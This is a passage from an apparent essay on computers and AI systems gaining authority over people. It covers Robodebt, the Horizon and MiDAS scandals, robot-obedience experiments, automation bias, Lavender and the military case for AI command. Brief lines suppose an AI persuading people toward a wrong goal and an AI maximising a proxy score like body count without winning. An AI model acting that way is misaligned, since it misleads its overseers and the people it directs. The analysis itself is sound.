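This protection was legally weak because due process binds governments and Columbia Gas was a private company. The judges had reasoned that the company was using state power because an Ohio statute allowed its workers to enter customers' premises. In 1974, the Supreme Court held that a private electricity company did not owe its customers due process, although later legislation reduced the ruling's effect, according to EBSCO's reference article *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co*. Chandler notes that in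 1975 the Sixth Circuit limited the due process part of its own *Palmer* decision to the facts of that case.

The U.S. Supreme Court treated publicly owned utilities differently in *Memphis Light, Gas and Water Division v. Craft* (1978), a case homeowners brought against a city utility. The Crafts' house had two sets of gas and electricity meters, and the utility billed them twice. Mrs. Craft missed work to visit its offices, but, according to FindLaw, the staff could not explain the double billing satisfactorily or suggest anywhere else to go. The justices held that a shut-off notice must tell customers how to dispute a bill. They also held that, before losing service, customers must be able to meet an employee with the authority to correct the bill, so an employee who can only read out what is on the screen would not be enough.

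Even a customer who gets a hearing may have little evidence besides her own word. Wein writes that computerised records usually outweigh bank customers' testimony. In *Judd v. Citibank* (1980), a woman denied making two cash machine withdrawals totalling $800 and produced a letter from her employer saying that she had been at work. The judge believed her and awarded her the money. In Colorado, a cash machine misdated a $608 deposit by two months. When the customer, a Mr. Stagg, demanded that the bank credit it, the bank filed a complaint for felony theft. He spent two days in jail and later recovered $50,000.

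Computer errors sometimes cost the institution instead. A driver whose insurance had lapsed killed a pedestrian, then sent in his late payment. The insurer's agent reported the death, but the computer still issued a notice reinstating the policy from a date before the accident. A federal appeals court ruled that the notice bound the insurer. Courts were thus willing to treat a computer's output as the company's act, and they left the company responsible for preventing outputs it didn't want.

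### How Robodebt invented income

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake to Columbia Gas's computer by replacing a measurement with an estimate. Centrelink, which pays social security, assesses benefits by the fortnight, and recipients report their earnings for each one. The tax office gave Centrelink only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. The scheme divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

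Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on a benefit, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |
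| Apparent undeclared income | None, as she claimed no benefit | A$1,000 per fortnight | A$13,000 |

Both methods give the right annual total, but averaging moves half of her wages into a period when she had none. Suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) With an averaged income of A$1,000 a fortnight, she would lose half of A$900, or A$450, and be entitled to only A$100. Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment is A$5,850, even though she owes nothing. Some debts also carried a 10% recovery fee, which would bring hers to A$6,435.

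Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But many people on benefits are casual workers, students with holiday jobs or people who have just lost work, so the method was least reliable for the people Centrelink was most likely to check.

Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax data was a reason for staff to investigate, and they could ask employers for payroll records. Under the automated scheme, which expanded nationally in 2016, Centrelink asked recipients to explain the mismatch themselves, often years after they had done the work. If they did not respond, or could not find old payslips or bank statements, Centrelink kept the averaged figure. At its peak the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of reviews staff had previously carried out in a year.

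The calculation also had no basis in law. A debt existed only if the person had received more than she was entitled to in particular fortnights, and an annual average cannot show that. *Computer says “no”* (Hogan-Doran, 2017), written while the scheme was running, used Centrelink's difficulties as an example of how an automation error could make a government decision legally invalid. One recognised ground for challenging a decision is that the decision-maker asked the wrong question. Robodebt in effect did this by assessing people's average earnings, when the law required an assessment of their earnings in each fortnight.

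Hogan-Doran also discusses whether the decision-maker, when a computer decides, is the official whose power the system uses, the policy-maker, the programmer or the computer itself. Justice Melissa Perry, an Australian judge whom Hogan-Doran quotes, warned that a law allowing an official to delegate a decision to another person does not necessarily allow delegation to a machine. Australia's Migration Act expressly lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, and treats those decisions as the minister's own. This settles who holds the authority, but someone still has to make sure the program applies the law correctly.

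Government lawyers warned officials in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. From 2017, some tribunal members set aside individual debts for the same reason. An appeal would have brought the question before a higher court, but the government did not appeal against those decisions and kept issuing debts to other people. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, it conceded that a debt based on averaging was invalid. It announced refunds the following year.

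By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court gave these figures in 2021, when he approved a settlement that included A$112 million in compensation.

In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that the cabinet had approved the scheme on misleading information and that officials had continued with it despite doubts about its legality. Two mothers told the commission about sons who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands. The commission recommended giving people affected by automated decisions a clear way to seek review and letting independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. In September 2025, after the inquiry had produced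 new evidence of what officials knew, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In Britain, the Post Office used computer records to accuse people of crimes. Many of its branches belong to subpostmasters, who run them as independent businesses. From 1999 the Post Office required them to use Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu. At the end of each accounting period, subpostmasters compared the cash and stock in their branches with the amounts that Horizon showed. If a branch had less, the Post Office treated the difference as the subpostmaster's debt.

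Horizon could create such a shortfall by itself. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash when the screen appeared to freeze. She pressed the key again, and the system recorded the delivery four times. Horizon's records then showed that the branch had received £32,000, so £24,000 appeared to be missing, though nobody had taken any money.

The software had no button for disputing a figure, and a subpostmaster had to accept an account for the period to go on trading normally. She could pay the shortfall or agree to settle it later. She could also ring a helpline, but many callers were told that nobody else was having the problem. Some subpostmasters signed accounts they knew were wrong, which exposed them to charges of false accounting.

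Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, refused to pay an alleged shortfall of about £25,000, and the Post Office sued him. He represented himself. In 2007 the judge held that the branch accounts were Castleton's own because he had signed them, so he had to prove them wrong. He could not, and the judge ordered him to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

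A 1984 law required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales to show that the computer was operating properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, just as the Post Office was introducing Horizon in its branches. Courts then presumed, under common law, that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Prosecutors still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but a defendant who blamed Horizon first needed some evidence of a fault, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs.

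Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data. In around 700 of these cases, the Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor.

A group action by 555 claimants led to the first thorough test of the software. In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's bugs could and did cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, but individual appeals were slow, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed hundreds of convictions at once.

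The first volume of the public inquiry's report, by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, was published in July 2025 and covered the harm to victims and their compensation. It found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal, and it criticised the compensation schemes as slow and complicated. By June 2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption about computers.

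### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. For almost two years the system could find a person guilty of fraud with no human involved.

The process usually began with a mismatch between what a claimant and an employer had reported. Some mismatches were false because MiDAS, like Robodebt, could average a worker's wages evenly across a quarter, including weeks when she had not worked. MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire asking, among other things, whether she had intentionally given false information, and she had ten days to answer. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. If a claimant did not reply, MiDAS treated this as grounds for a finding of fraud.

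People could have to repay the alleged overpayment plus a penalty of four times that amount, so a $1,000 error could cost someone $5,000 before interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds, and some people learned of the accusation only when it did.

The agency reviewed 22,427 of the automatic findings and reversed 93% of them. A fuller review found errors in about 85% of 40,195 automatic findings and about 44% of 22,589 cases in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap is not an exact measure of the effect of human involvement. The results do suggest that staff involvement reduced errors but was far from enough to prevent them.

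The state refunded about $21 million. Claimants also sued for damages in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled they could seek money from the state for due process violations, and the state agreed later that year to pay $20 million.

### How the burden of proof moves to the recipient

A creditor normally has to prove a debt, and an agency has to prove an allegation of fraud. Except in parts of the Horizon litigation, the law on this did not formally change. But the institution could treat a computer record as proof and begin collecting first, and it would stop only if the recipient produced better evidence in time. The same change in sequence occurs in Yasseri and colleagues' example of AI recommendations that become default assignments.

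The evidence recipients needed was also unusually hard to get. A Robodebt recipient had to show that she had earned nothing in particular weeks years earlier, and there are no payslips for weeks without work. A subpostmaster had to show that software she could not inspect had failed. In both cases the institution had better access to the relevant records, or more power to obtain them, than the person it accused.

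Staff were less and less able to help. Ford's agent saw the receipts but still had to take the car. The utility's employees in Memphis could not resolve the double billing, and helpline staff at the Post Office could see only a shortfall on the account. Institutions bought these systems partly to save money on human judgement, so having staff reconsider many of the outputs would have defeated much of the purpose. People also tend to defer to machines, but even a thoroughly sceptical employee could have done little without the authority to correct a bill.

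Appeals did not solve the problem, since each one corrected a single case. Even if hundreds of people win, the software will keep producing the same error unless someone is responsible for looking for the common cause. Centrelink lost in the tribunal and kept raising debts the same way. The Post Office treated complaints about Horizon as separate incidents, each possibly caused by a dishonest subpostmaster. Many people never appealed, because they didn't see the notice, couldn't afford a lawyer or assumed the computer must be right.

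Errors also look like successes to the institution that makes them. If someone pays a false debt, the institution records the payment as money recovered, and its accounts don't distinguish it from payment of a genuine debt. In London, by contrast, bad ambulance allocations caused visible chaos within hours.

Even a fairly accurate system is dangerous when it is used on many people. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 claimants commit fraud, and that software flags 90% of them but also flags 5% of honest claimants. It accuses 900 fraudsters and 4,950 honest people, so about 85% of the people accused are innocent. A manager who knew only that the software was right about 95% of the time could easily believe that most of them were guilty. A human investigator with the same error rates would do the same harm per case, but would handle far fewer cases before somebody noticed the errors.

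### Orders that leave no time for a dispute

Billing is an imperfect precedent for military orders, because a wrong bill can be cancelled and the money returned, but nobody can undo an order once soldiers have acted on it. Still, enforcing a bill can do permanent harm, and in these cases enforcement began while the demand was still in doubt. The gas company could apologise and restore service, but that would not have helped if a child had already frozen to death. Subpostmasters went to prison, and some people died before the institutions admitted any mistake.

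Time is the more important difference. The remedies in *Palmer* and *Craft* all delay enforcement until a person with sufficient authority has looked at the dispute. Delay costs a gas company very little, since the customer will still owe the money next week if the bill is correct.

A remedy of this kind can work in the switch case, since the switch can stay open while someone checks the line. A longer power cut could be serious for a hospital, but it usually does much less harm than electrocuting someone. The billing cases also suggest that the operator should have to establish that the line is clear. The worker's report that his colleague is there should be enough to stop the order, without further proof. Centrelink did the reverse when it let an averaged figure override a person's own account of her earnings.

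For the platoon, a delay has the same effect as a refusal, and putting the burden of proof on the system would not help, because 60 seconds is too short to meet it. These scandals also do not justify ignoring the order. The Michigan error rate reflects a badly designed fraud-detection process, and a well-tested system for locating artillery might be right far more often than the soldiers.

Some differences between military orders and bills may also favour the machine. An agency can gain money from a false debt until a court intervenes, but an army that sends its soldiers to the wrong place can lose them, so commanders have a stronger reason to find errors. However, they may have more trouble recognising them. If the platoon leaves the building and takes casualties, people will naturally blame the enemy and may never learn that the building was safe. If the artillery never comes, it may be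 unclear whether the system was wrong or the enemy changed its plans.

Software that commands a battle could also repeat a mistake faster than any billing computer, because one fault could affect every platoon in the same minute. Robodebt ran for years before the government conceded that it was unlawful, and Horizon's victims waited about two decades for the High Court's findings. Those delays were disastrous, but refunds and quashed convictions could still help most of the people affected. After a battle, a dispute could compensate only the survivors and the families of the dead, so checking would have to happen mostly before the operation, through testing and limits on what the system may order.

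## How people respond to instructions from machines

An organisation that lets an AI give orders needs people to follow the correct ones and question the wrong ones. In the precedents, pilots often did not follow TCAS although they had a duty to, while Robodebt recipients and subpostmasters paid money they did not owe. Psychologists and roboticists have studied obedience to machines more directly. In their experiments, a robot usually tells people to do something they would rather not do, with a human in the same role for comparison.

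Most of these experiments borrow from Stanley Milgram's work at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter in a lab coat told each participant to give another person electric shocks of increasing strength for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the other person was an actor. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter gave a fixed series of increasingly firm prompts. In the first published version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

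### Renaming files for a robot

In *Placing robots in positions of authority* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues at the University of Manitoba replaced the shocks with a boring task. Participants changed file extensions from .jpg to .png by hand, in batches that could run to thousands of files. Two of the researchers describe the procedure in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). The researchers told participants three times that they were free to leave. Anyone who tried to stop heard up to four prompts, from "Please continue. We need more data" to "The experiment requires that you continue." The session ended after 80 minutes, or earlier if the participant still insisted on leaving after the last prompt.

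IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* describes an experiment with two groups of about 14 people. The experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat for one group and a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice, for the other. The researchers introduced the robot as having advanced artificial intelligence, but someone in the next room was controlling it. With the human, 86% of participants worked to the end, compared with 46% with the robot.

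Participants argued with the robot and offered it compromises. Some said afterwards that they had thought it might be broken, but they carried on anyway. Many also pointed out during the argument that they were allowed to leave, but they stayed.

Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, repeated the task with other machines. A disc-shaped Roomba got 38% of people to finish and a computer server with lights and sounds got 50%, so the humanoid robot had no clear advantage. They also found no effect from people believing the robot was autonomous, and suggested that its perceived status as an authority might matter more. An AI that directs soldiers or line crews would probably reach them through a radio or a tablet, so the server may be the most relevant comparison.

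The gap was smaller in a more recent experiment at SWPS University in Poland. Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) had either a person or a humanoid robot supervise people doing a tedious task, and 75% obeyed the person while 63% obeyed the robot. Participants also worked more slowly and less effectively under the robot, so the obedience rate alone can overstate a machine's authority. If a platoon has 60 seconds to leave a building, soldiers who obey slowly may be little better off than soldiers who refuse.

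### Electric shocks on a robot's instructions

Some of the same psychologists had already run an experiment closer to Milgram's original. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), a robot instructed 20 people to shock a learner by pressing buttons, and a professor instructed another 20. Ethical rules limited the experiment to ten buttons, with a supposed maximum of 150 volts, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*. In each group, 18 people pressed all ten. The two who defied the professor stopped at buttons 7 and 9, and the two who defied the robot both stopped at button 8.

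This does not show that the robot had as much authority as the professor. Almost everyone obeyed both, which left little room for a difference to appear, and with 20 people in each group the study could easily have missed a real gap of 15 percentage points. The procedure also stopped at about the point where the learner first demands to be let out in well-known versions of Milgram's experiment, so it left out most of the range in which Milgram's participants refused. But if the participants believed the shocks were real, nearly all were willing to hurt a stranger because a robot told them to, at least when a university had put the robot in charge.

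### Air Force cadets and a robot coach

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) is the closest thing to a military test, because it used a task that soldiers might actually do. Participants looked for four kinds of hostile vehicle in blurry radar images. They could practise for as long as they liked before a test, while a coach announced their results. The coach was a woman, a Nao robot or a modified Roomba. The first four times a participant asked to move on to the test, the coach urged more practice, however well the person was doing. On the fourth occasion, the coach called the person's performance "sufficient" but said it was "absolutely essential" to continue. The practice ended at the fifth request, and there was no test.

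The researchers measured how long people kept working between their first request and their fifth. Among 60 civilians, the average was about 21.5 minutes with the human coach and just under 10 with either robot. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, expecting people with military training to be more compliant. They also added Baxter, a robot about six feet tall, in case the first two had seemed too small and cute to be taken seriously. The cadets continued for an average of 27.6 minutes with the human and just over nine with the robots. The time was shortest with Baxter, at 7.8 minutes.

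Haring and colleagues concluded that military personnel are probably no more compliant with robots than civilians are, but they did not test the difference between the two samples statistically, and most of the cadets were in their first year. The cadets' human coach was a fourth-year cadet, senior to most of the people she coached, whereas the robots had no rank. Part of her influence may therefore have come from her place in the hierarchy. If so, an air force might be able to give a machine some of the same influence by giving it a formal position.

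People who kept going for a robot were about as accurate as those who kept going for the human, which suggests they were not just pretending to work. But several complained afterwards that the coach's feedback had not helped them. The study had no group without a coach, so people may have worked some of the extra minutes for reasons other than obedience.

### Robots at the exit

Volunteers in a laboratory know that researchers are running the session, so when they obey a robot, they may really be obeying the researchers. To avoid this, two roboticists in Sydney tested members of the public they had not recruited. On two Sunday afternoons, they put a PR2, a large two-armed robot, in front of an exit from a public building. The robot told people who approached that the exit was closed and to use another one 30 metres away. There was enough room to walk around the robot.

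In one version, the robot only spoke and held a sign, and 29 of 37 people (78%) went to the other exit. In the other, it had no sign but rose up and spread its arms if someone kept coming. People rated this version as more aggressive, and only 29 of 48 (60%) complied. The difference could be due to chance, or to the lack of a sign, since the sign may have made the closure look official. Still, there was no indication that intimidation helped. Those who complied in the second version tended to feel safer around the robot than those who did not, but this difference was also inconclusive.

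*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with a realistic simulated emergency. A robot led each participant to a meeting room. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and filled the hallway with artificial smoke. The robot, which carried a sign calling it an emergency guide, pointed to a way out. All 26 participants followed it, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

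In a follow-up with only six people, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Science in Poland reports that most people accepted its suggestion. The original result was a little weaker, since some just stood beside the robot and waited. But most did not leave through the safe door they had used to enter.

### Why obedience varied so much

| Instruction | Obeyed a human | Obeyed a machine |
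|---|---|---|
| Rename files for 80 minutes | 86% | 46% (Nao) |
| Carry on with a tedious task | 75% | 63% |
| Give shocks up to 150 volts | 90% | 90% |
| Keep practising (civilians) | 21.5 minutes | 9.7 minutes |
| Keep practising (cadets) | 27.6 minutes | 9.3 minutes |
| Use another exit | Not tested | 78% or 60% |
| Follow a robot in a staged fire | Not tested | 100% |

The highest figure comes from the staged fire, where people had to act quickly and had reason to think the robot knew something they did not. Someone renaming files has as much information as the robot about whether the task is worthwhile. By this reasoning, the platoon would be more likely to obey than the Manitoba results suggest, because the soldiers cannot see the artillery and have little time. But following the robot out of a smoky building also felt safe, whereas the platoon has to leave a building that seems safe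 and cross visibly dangerous ground.

People's responses also depend on whose authority they think is behind the machine's instructions. The Manitoba researchers noticed that participants could shift the authority from the robot to a person, as when they felt they owed their cooperation to the researchers who had recruited them. Soldiers might similarly obey an AI because they assume a colonel has approved its orders, and might react differently if they learned that nobody had. An organisation could get more obedience by having someone approve the orders, or by leaving people unsure whether anyone had.

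Refusing had almost no consequences in any of these experiments. It meant an awkward conversation in Manitoba and an extra click for the cadets, and nobody risked dismissal or a court martial. Such penalties would presumably make people more obedient. But obeying also demanded little. People gave up some time or walked 30 metres, and even those who thought they were hurting someone else were in no danger themselves. An army therefore cannot use these percentages to predict how many soldiers would cross open ground under fire because a machine told them to.

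The machines in most of these studies also used fixed phrases. A current AI system could give reasons and answer objections, and its ability to persuade people would be a separate danger if it pursued the wrong goal.

### Automation bias

The Manitoba participants disagreed with the instruction they obeyed, but a person showing automation bias may never form her own opinion, because she relies on the machine's output instead of looking for herself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in 1996.

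*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students monitored gauges during a simulated flight. The gauges were always right. Some students also had a computerised aid, which announced events and recommended responses and was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

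The students with the aid had all the information the other students had, and more, but still did worse in these cases. No one was pressing them to obey, and they could have checked the aid by looking at another part of the display, which is far easier than any check the platoon could make.

Automation bias and reluctant obedience need different remedies. If a line worker believes his colleague is still on the line but closes the switch because he fears his supervisor, protecting him from punishment for refusing could help. But if he closes it because the screen shows "clear" and he never thinks about his colleague, a right to refuse makes no difference, since he has no objection to raise.

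### How a computer comes to have authority

In *Computer says no: understanding digital authority*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, Weggemans (2025) tries to explain why people defer to computers, focusing on de facto authority.

Cognitive psychologists use the term "script" for what people know about how familiar situations usually go. In a restaurant, for example, people know to find a table, read the menu and signal to a waiter without having to work this out each time. People also learn scripts for dealing with authority, beginning in childhood with parents and teachers. A uniform, a title or an official-looking desk can trigger such a script, leading people to comply with little conscious thought.

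Computers can give the same kind of cue. They now do work that officials and experts used to do, such as deciding on loans and screening passengers, and they often have impressive names. Weggemans cites experiments by Clifford Nass and colleagues in which even trivial cues had an effect. People who watched news reports on a television labelled as a news set rated them higher than people who watched the same reports on a set labelled as showing both news and entertainment. In another, people rated a computer they had worked with more favourably when that computer asked for the evaluation than when a different one did, as if they were being polite.

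Three of Weggemans's examples come from the US system for checking airline passengers against terrorist watch lists. The government had certified James Robinson, a pilot, to carry a gun in the cockpit, but he had trouble boarding his own plane because his name was on a list. Airline staff refused to let federal air marshals board flights they were supposed to protect. In Florida, an 18-month-old girl had to leave a plane after the system flagged her.

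No one at the gate can have believed that the toddler was a terrorist, so automation bias is a poor explanation for that case. The staff may have been following a script, as Weggemans suggests, but a simpler possibility is that they had no power to clear a flagged passenger, or expected to lose their jobs if they let the wrong one through. Like Ford's repossession agent, they may have seen the error perfectly well. Weggemans also asks whether people in such situations recognise the authority of the technology or that of its designers. Deference to the machine and fear of the organisation look the same from outside, and an organisation that wants staff to speak up would have to deal with both.

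### Twenty seconds per target

Together, these pressures can turn advice into a de facto order. The best-known military example is an account of how Israel chose targets in Gaza after October 2023. The journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) reported the testimony of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers in *Lavender*, an article for +972 Magazine. They described a system, also called Lavender, that rated how likely people were to be militants and at one point marked as many as 37,000.

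Formally, officers still had to approve each target. According to the testimony, the army checked a sample of a few hundred names by hand about two weeks into the war, found that the system was right about 90% of the time, and then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure the target was a man. Abraham's sources said that when the system classified someone as a militant, they were in effect asked to treat that as an order.

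The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law and the military's own directives. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because the officers are anonymous and the military has not released the records.

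Both accounts could be partly true, because the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did. If the officers are right, a person had to approve each name and was formally required to check it, but little checking took place. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 180 names in an hour. If 10% of them were wrong, 18 approvals would be mistakes, and confirming that the target was male would catch few of them. A careful review of each file might take an hour or more, and avoiding such delays is part of the military case for AI command.

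Approving a name took seconds and was what everybody else did. Someone who wanted to reject one would have had to find evidence against the system's assessment while more names were waiting.

### Managers made of software

Warehouses use machine instructions on a much larger scale, and the consequences of refusal are easier to see there. Citing a letter from one of Amazon's lawyers, Colin Lecher reported in *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for "productivity"* (The Verge, 2019) that the company's software tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors. One site in Baltimore dismissed about 300 people for this reason in roughly a year. Amazon said that supervisors could override the process. Even so, an instruction to fetch the next item is effectively an order if ignoring it lowers a score that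 can get the worker fired.

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) examines how this kind of authority develops in less regimented workplaces, based on interviews with 16 people in the United States who regularly used AI systems at work. The doctors among them treated the software as an assistant and made the final decisions themselves. Bank staff had to explain the software's loan refusals, often without understanding them. For five others, including two crew members at a chain and a director of recruiting, the system worked as a manager, in that everyone expected them to follow its output.

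Some of these five were formally free to disagree. The recruiting director said that the team usually followed the AI's recommendation unless someone had a very strong reason not to, and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Only people who disagreed had to explain themselves, as in Yasseri and colleagues' example of default assignments.

The crew members described something closer to direct orders, and they did not always obey. One said that someone came in once a week to check whether staff were following the system, and that after a complaint they would follow it for a while, then go back to doing what they preferred. Lee and colleagues also cite research on warehouse workers who get around the metrics while appearing to comply. A supply chain analyst complained that when people ignore the system, "it breaks everything for everyone else."

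Five people are too few to show how common any of this is, and none of them worked in a warehouse. But the interviews concern systems that people had used for at least three months, so they add something the experiments could not capture. One crew member, whose assignments now came from software, missed talking to managers and colleagues, which had been a way to ask questions and negotiate exceptions. If an army replaced a sergeant's instructions with a machine's, soldiers might likewise have nobody to ask whether an order was a mistake.

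### Obeying the right orders

A formal right to refuse does little good if people seldom use it. Almost half of the Manitoba participants stayed with a robot although they knew they could leave, and the recruiting director's team rarely overruled its software. Rules that let soldiers reject an AI's orders could therefore seem reassuring but have little effect, especially if soldiers had to give a written justification for refusing but not for obeying.

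Weaker obedience also has a disadvantage. People would expect an AI commander to be faster than a human one and to coordinate many units at once, but both advantages depend on the units obeying it. If soldiers obeyed it much less often or more slowly than they obey officers, an army could lose more than it gained. As at Überlingen, partial obedience might even be worse than none, for instance if two platoons were supposed to cover each other's movements and only one obeyed.

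People's ability to tell good orders from bad ones matters most. Suppose a system issues 100 orders, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and soldiers refuse half of them at random. On average, they carry out 45 good orders and 5 bad ones, which prevents half of the mistakes but loses half of the benefit. If they instead refused only 10 orders, 8 of them wrong, they would carry out 88 good orders and 2 bad ones, so they would be much safer even though they obeyed far more often.

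The experiments with robots provide little evidence about whether people can tell good instructions from bad ones, because they mostly tested instructions that were pointless, harmful or arbitrary. A high rate of obedience counted as worrying, and people had few good orders to reject by mistake. The TCAS data have the opposite limitation, since the instructions were nearly always worth following. Skitka and colleagues tested this ability more directly by including both correct and incorrect recommendations, and the students in their study caught only about a third of the incorrect ones. No published experiment appears to test how people respond to an AI's orders in real combat or in the live operation of a power grid.

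Before giving a system any authority, organisations could measure how often their people notice mistaken orders. Airport security services already test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. A grid company could occasionally tell line workers in a simulator to close a switch while a colleague was still on the line, and an army could include mistaken orders in its exercises. The line workers would have a fair chance of noticing the mistake, since they may know where their colleague is, but a platoon would probably do no better than guess.

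## The military case for AI command

Since the platoon cannot check the order to leave the building, its best course depends on whether the system usually commands better than an officer would. Sparrow and Henschke expect AI systems to reach that point in many kinds of operation. Their case for minotaur teams has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Software will match people at the mental work of command before robots match people at the physical work of soldiering.
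2. As combat gets faster, the side that directs its forces faster gains an advantage.
3. Commanders owe their troops protection from avoidable risk, including fire from their own side.
4. Armies will therefore have strong reasons to let AI systems direct human soldiers.

The first premise explains why an army would still have people to direct. If robots matched soldiers as soon as software matched officers, an army could replace both. The other two premises are reasons to let AI direct those people, one about winning and the other about keeping soldiers alive. Sparrow and Henschke add that a country fighting for a just cause has a moral reason to field the most powerful force it can. They call the case remarkably strong, but don't reach a final conclusion because of moral objections to machine command.

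### Software officers and human soldiers

Sparrow and Henschke illustrate the first premise with artillery. Several people have to tow a gun into place and load it, while a computer can already identify, track and rank targets. On a warship, people will have to load weapons and service engines for the foreseeable future, but software could choose the route and run the air defences. Drones make robots seem more capable than they are, because the air has few obstacles and a drone rarely has to pick anything up. Long-haul trucking already divides work in a similar way. Logistics software assigns the routes, sensors report on the driver's speed and performance, and the human drives.

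Robots have improved since Sparrow and Henschke wrote this in 2023. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade reported that it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with drones and ground robots and no infantry. In July 2025, another brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines. These are the brigades' own accounts, and people mostly steered the robots remotely. Humans were therefore directing machines, whereas in a minotaur team a machine directs humans.

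Remote control weakens the first premise, since an army can use it to keep soldiers out of danger before anyone has built a robot that can cross mud and rubble on its own. But a remote-controlled robot depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam, and it still needs people to operate, load and repair it. An AI could direct all of those people. If robots ever needed no people at all, there would be nobody left to command, and the dispute would become the one about autonomous weapons.

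Sparrow and Henschke recommend that any society that wants to keep machines from commanding people spend heavily on robotics. They also warn that this could backfire, because the software that would let a robot cope with rough ground might also make AI better at strategy.

### Planning in wargames and in war

The first premise also includes the claim that software can match officers at planning, which is harder to test. The best-known answer is Scharre's case for centaurs, or teams of people and machines, in *Centaur Warfighting* (2016). As Sparrow and Henschke summarise his view, these teams should usually beat either people or machines alone, because machines are better at combining large amounts of data, reacting quickly and striking precisely, while people are better at handling unexpected situations and making moral judgements.

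Sparrow and Henschke reply that the setting often makes the difficult judgements easy. In a particular battle, every enemy submarine or tank may be a legitimate target, and existing AI can tell a submarine from a fishing boat. This reply works better at sea than in the platoon's town, where some people are civilians. Scharre's argument also leaves open who should lead, because human and machine abilities can complement each other whichever one directs the other.

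Sparrow and Henschke concede that if war only meant moving units on a screen, as in a wargame, machines would already direct it better than people. It is much harder to represent real weapons and units, the terrain, and the people who live there in a simulation. They expect command algorithms to become possible once simulations improve enough.

A simulation also needs a score, which may measure the wrong thing. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article on an AI planning system called COA-GPT, recalls the "body count" of enemy dead that US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara used in Vietnam, which was a poor guide to who was winning. An AI that learned to maximise such a number could become very good at raising it without bringing victory closer. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) raises the related objection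 that China's AI simulations lack the unpredictability of real combat.

Some of the reported gains are only in speed. The U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* reports that 32 students at the college used an AI-enabled wargame to test their plans. They completed nine turns in a day, compared with about two in a game with dice. More turns let officers compare more plans, which is useful if the game is realistic. If it gets the effects of terrain wrong, they practise the same mistake more often.

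*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 that tested planning more directly. In one, officers on a staff course played a game set in the Pacific using Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked reasonable but ignored resource limits, and the players took 30 minutes to notice. Even then, one of them defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

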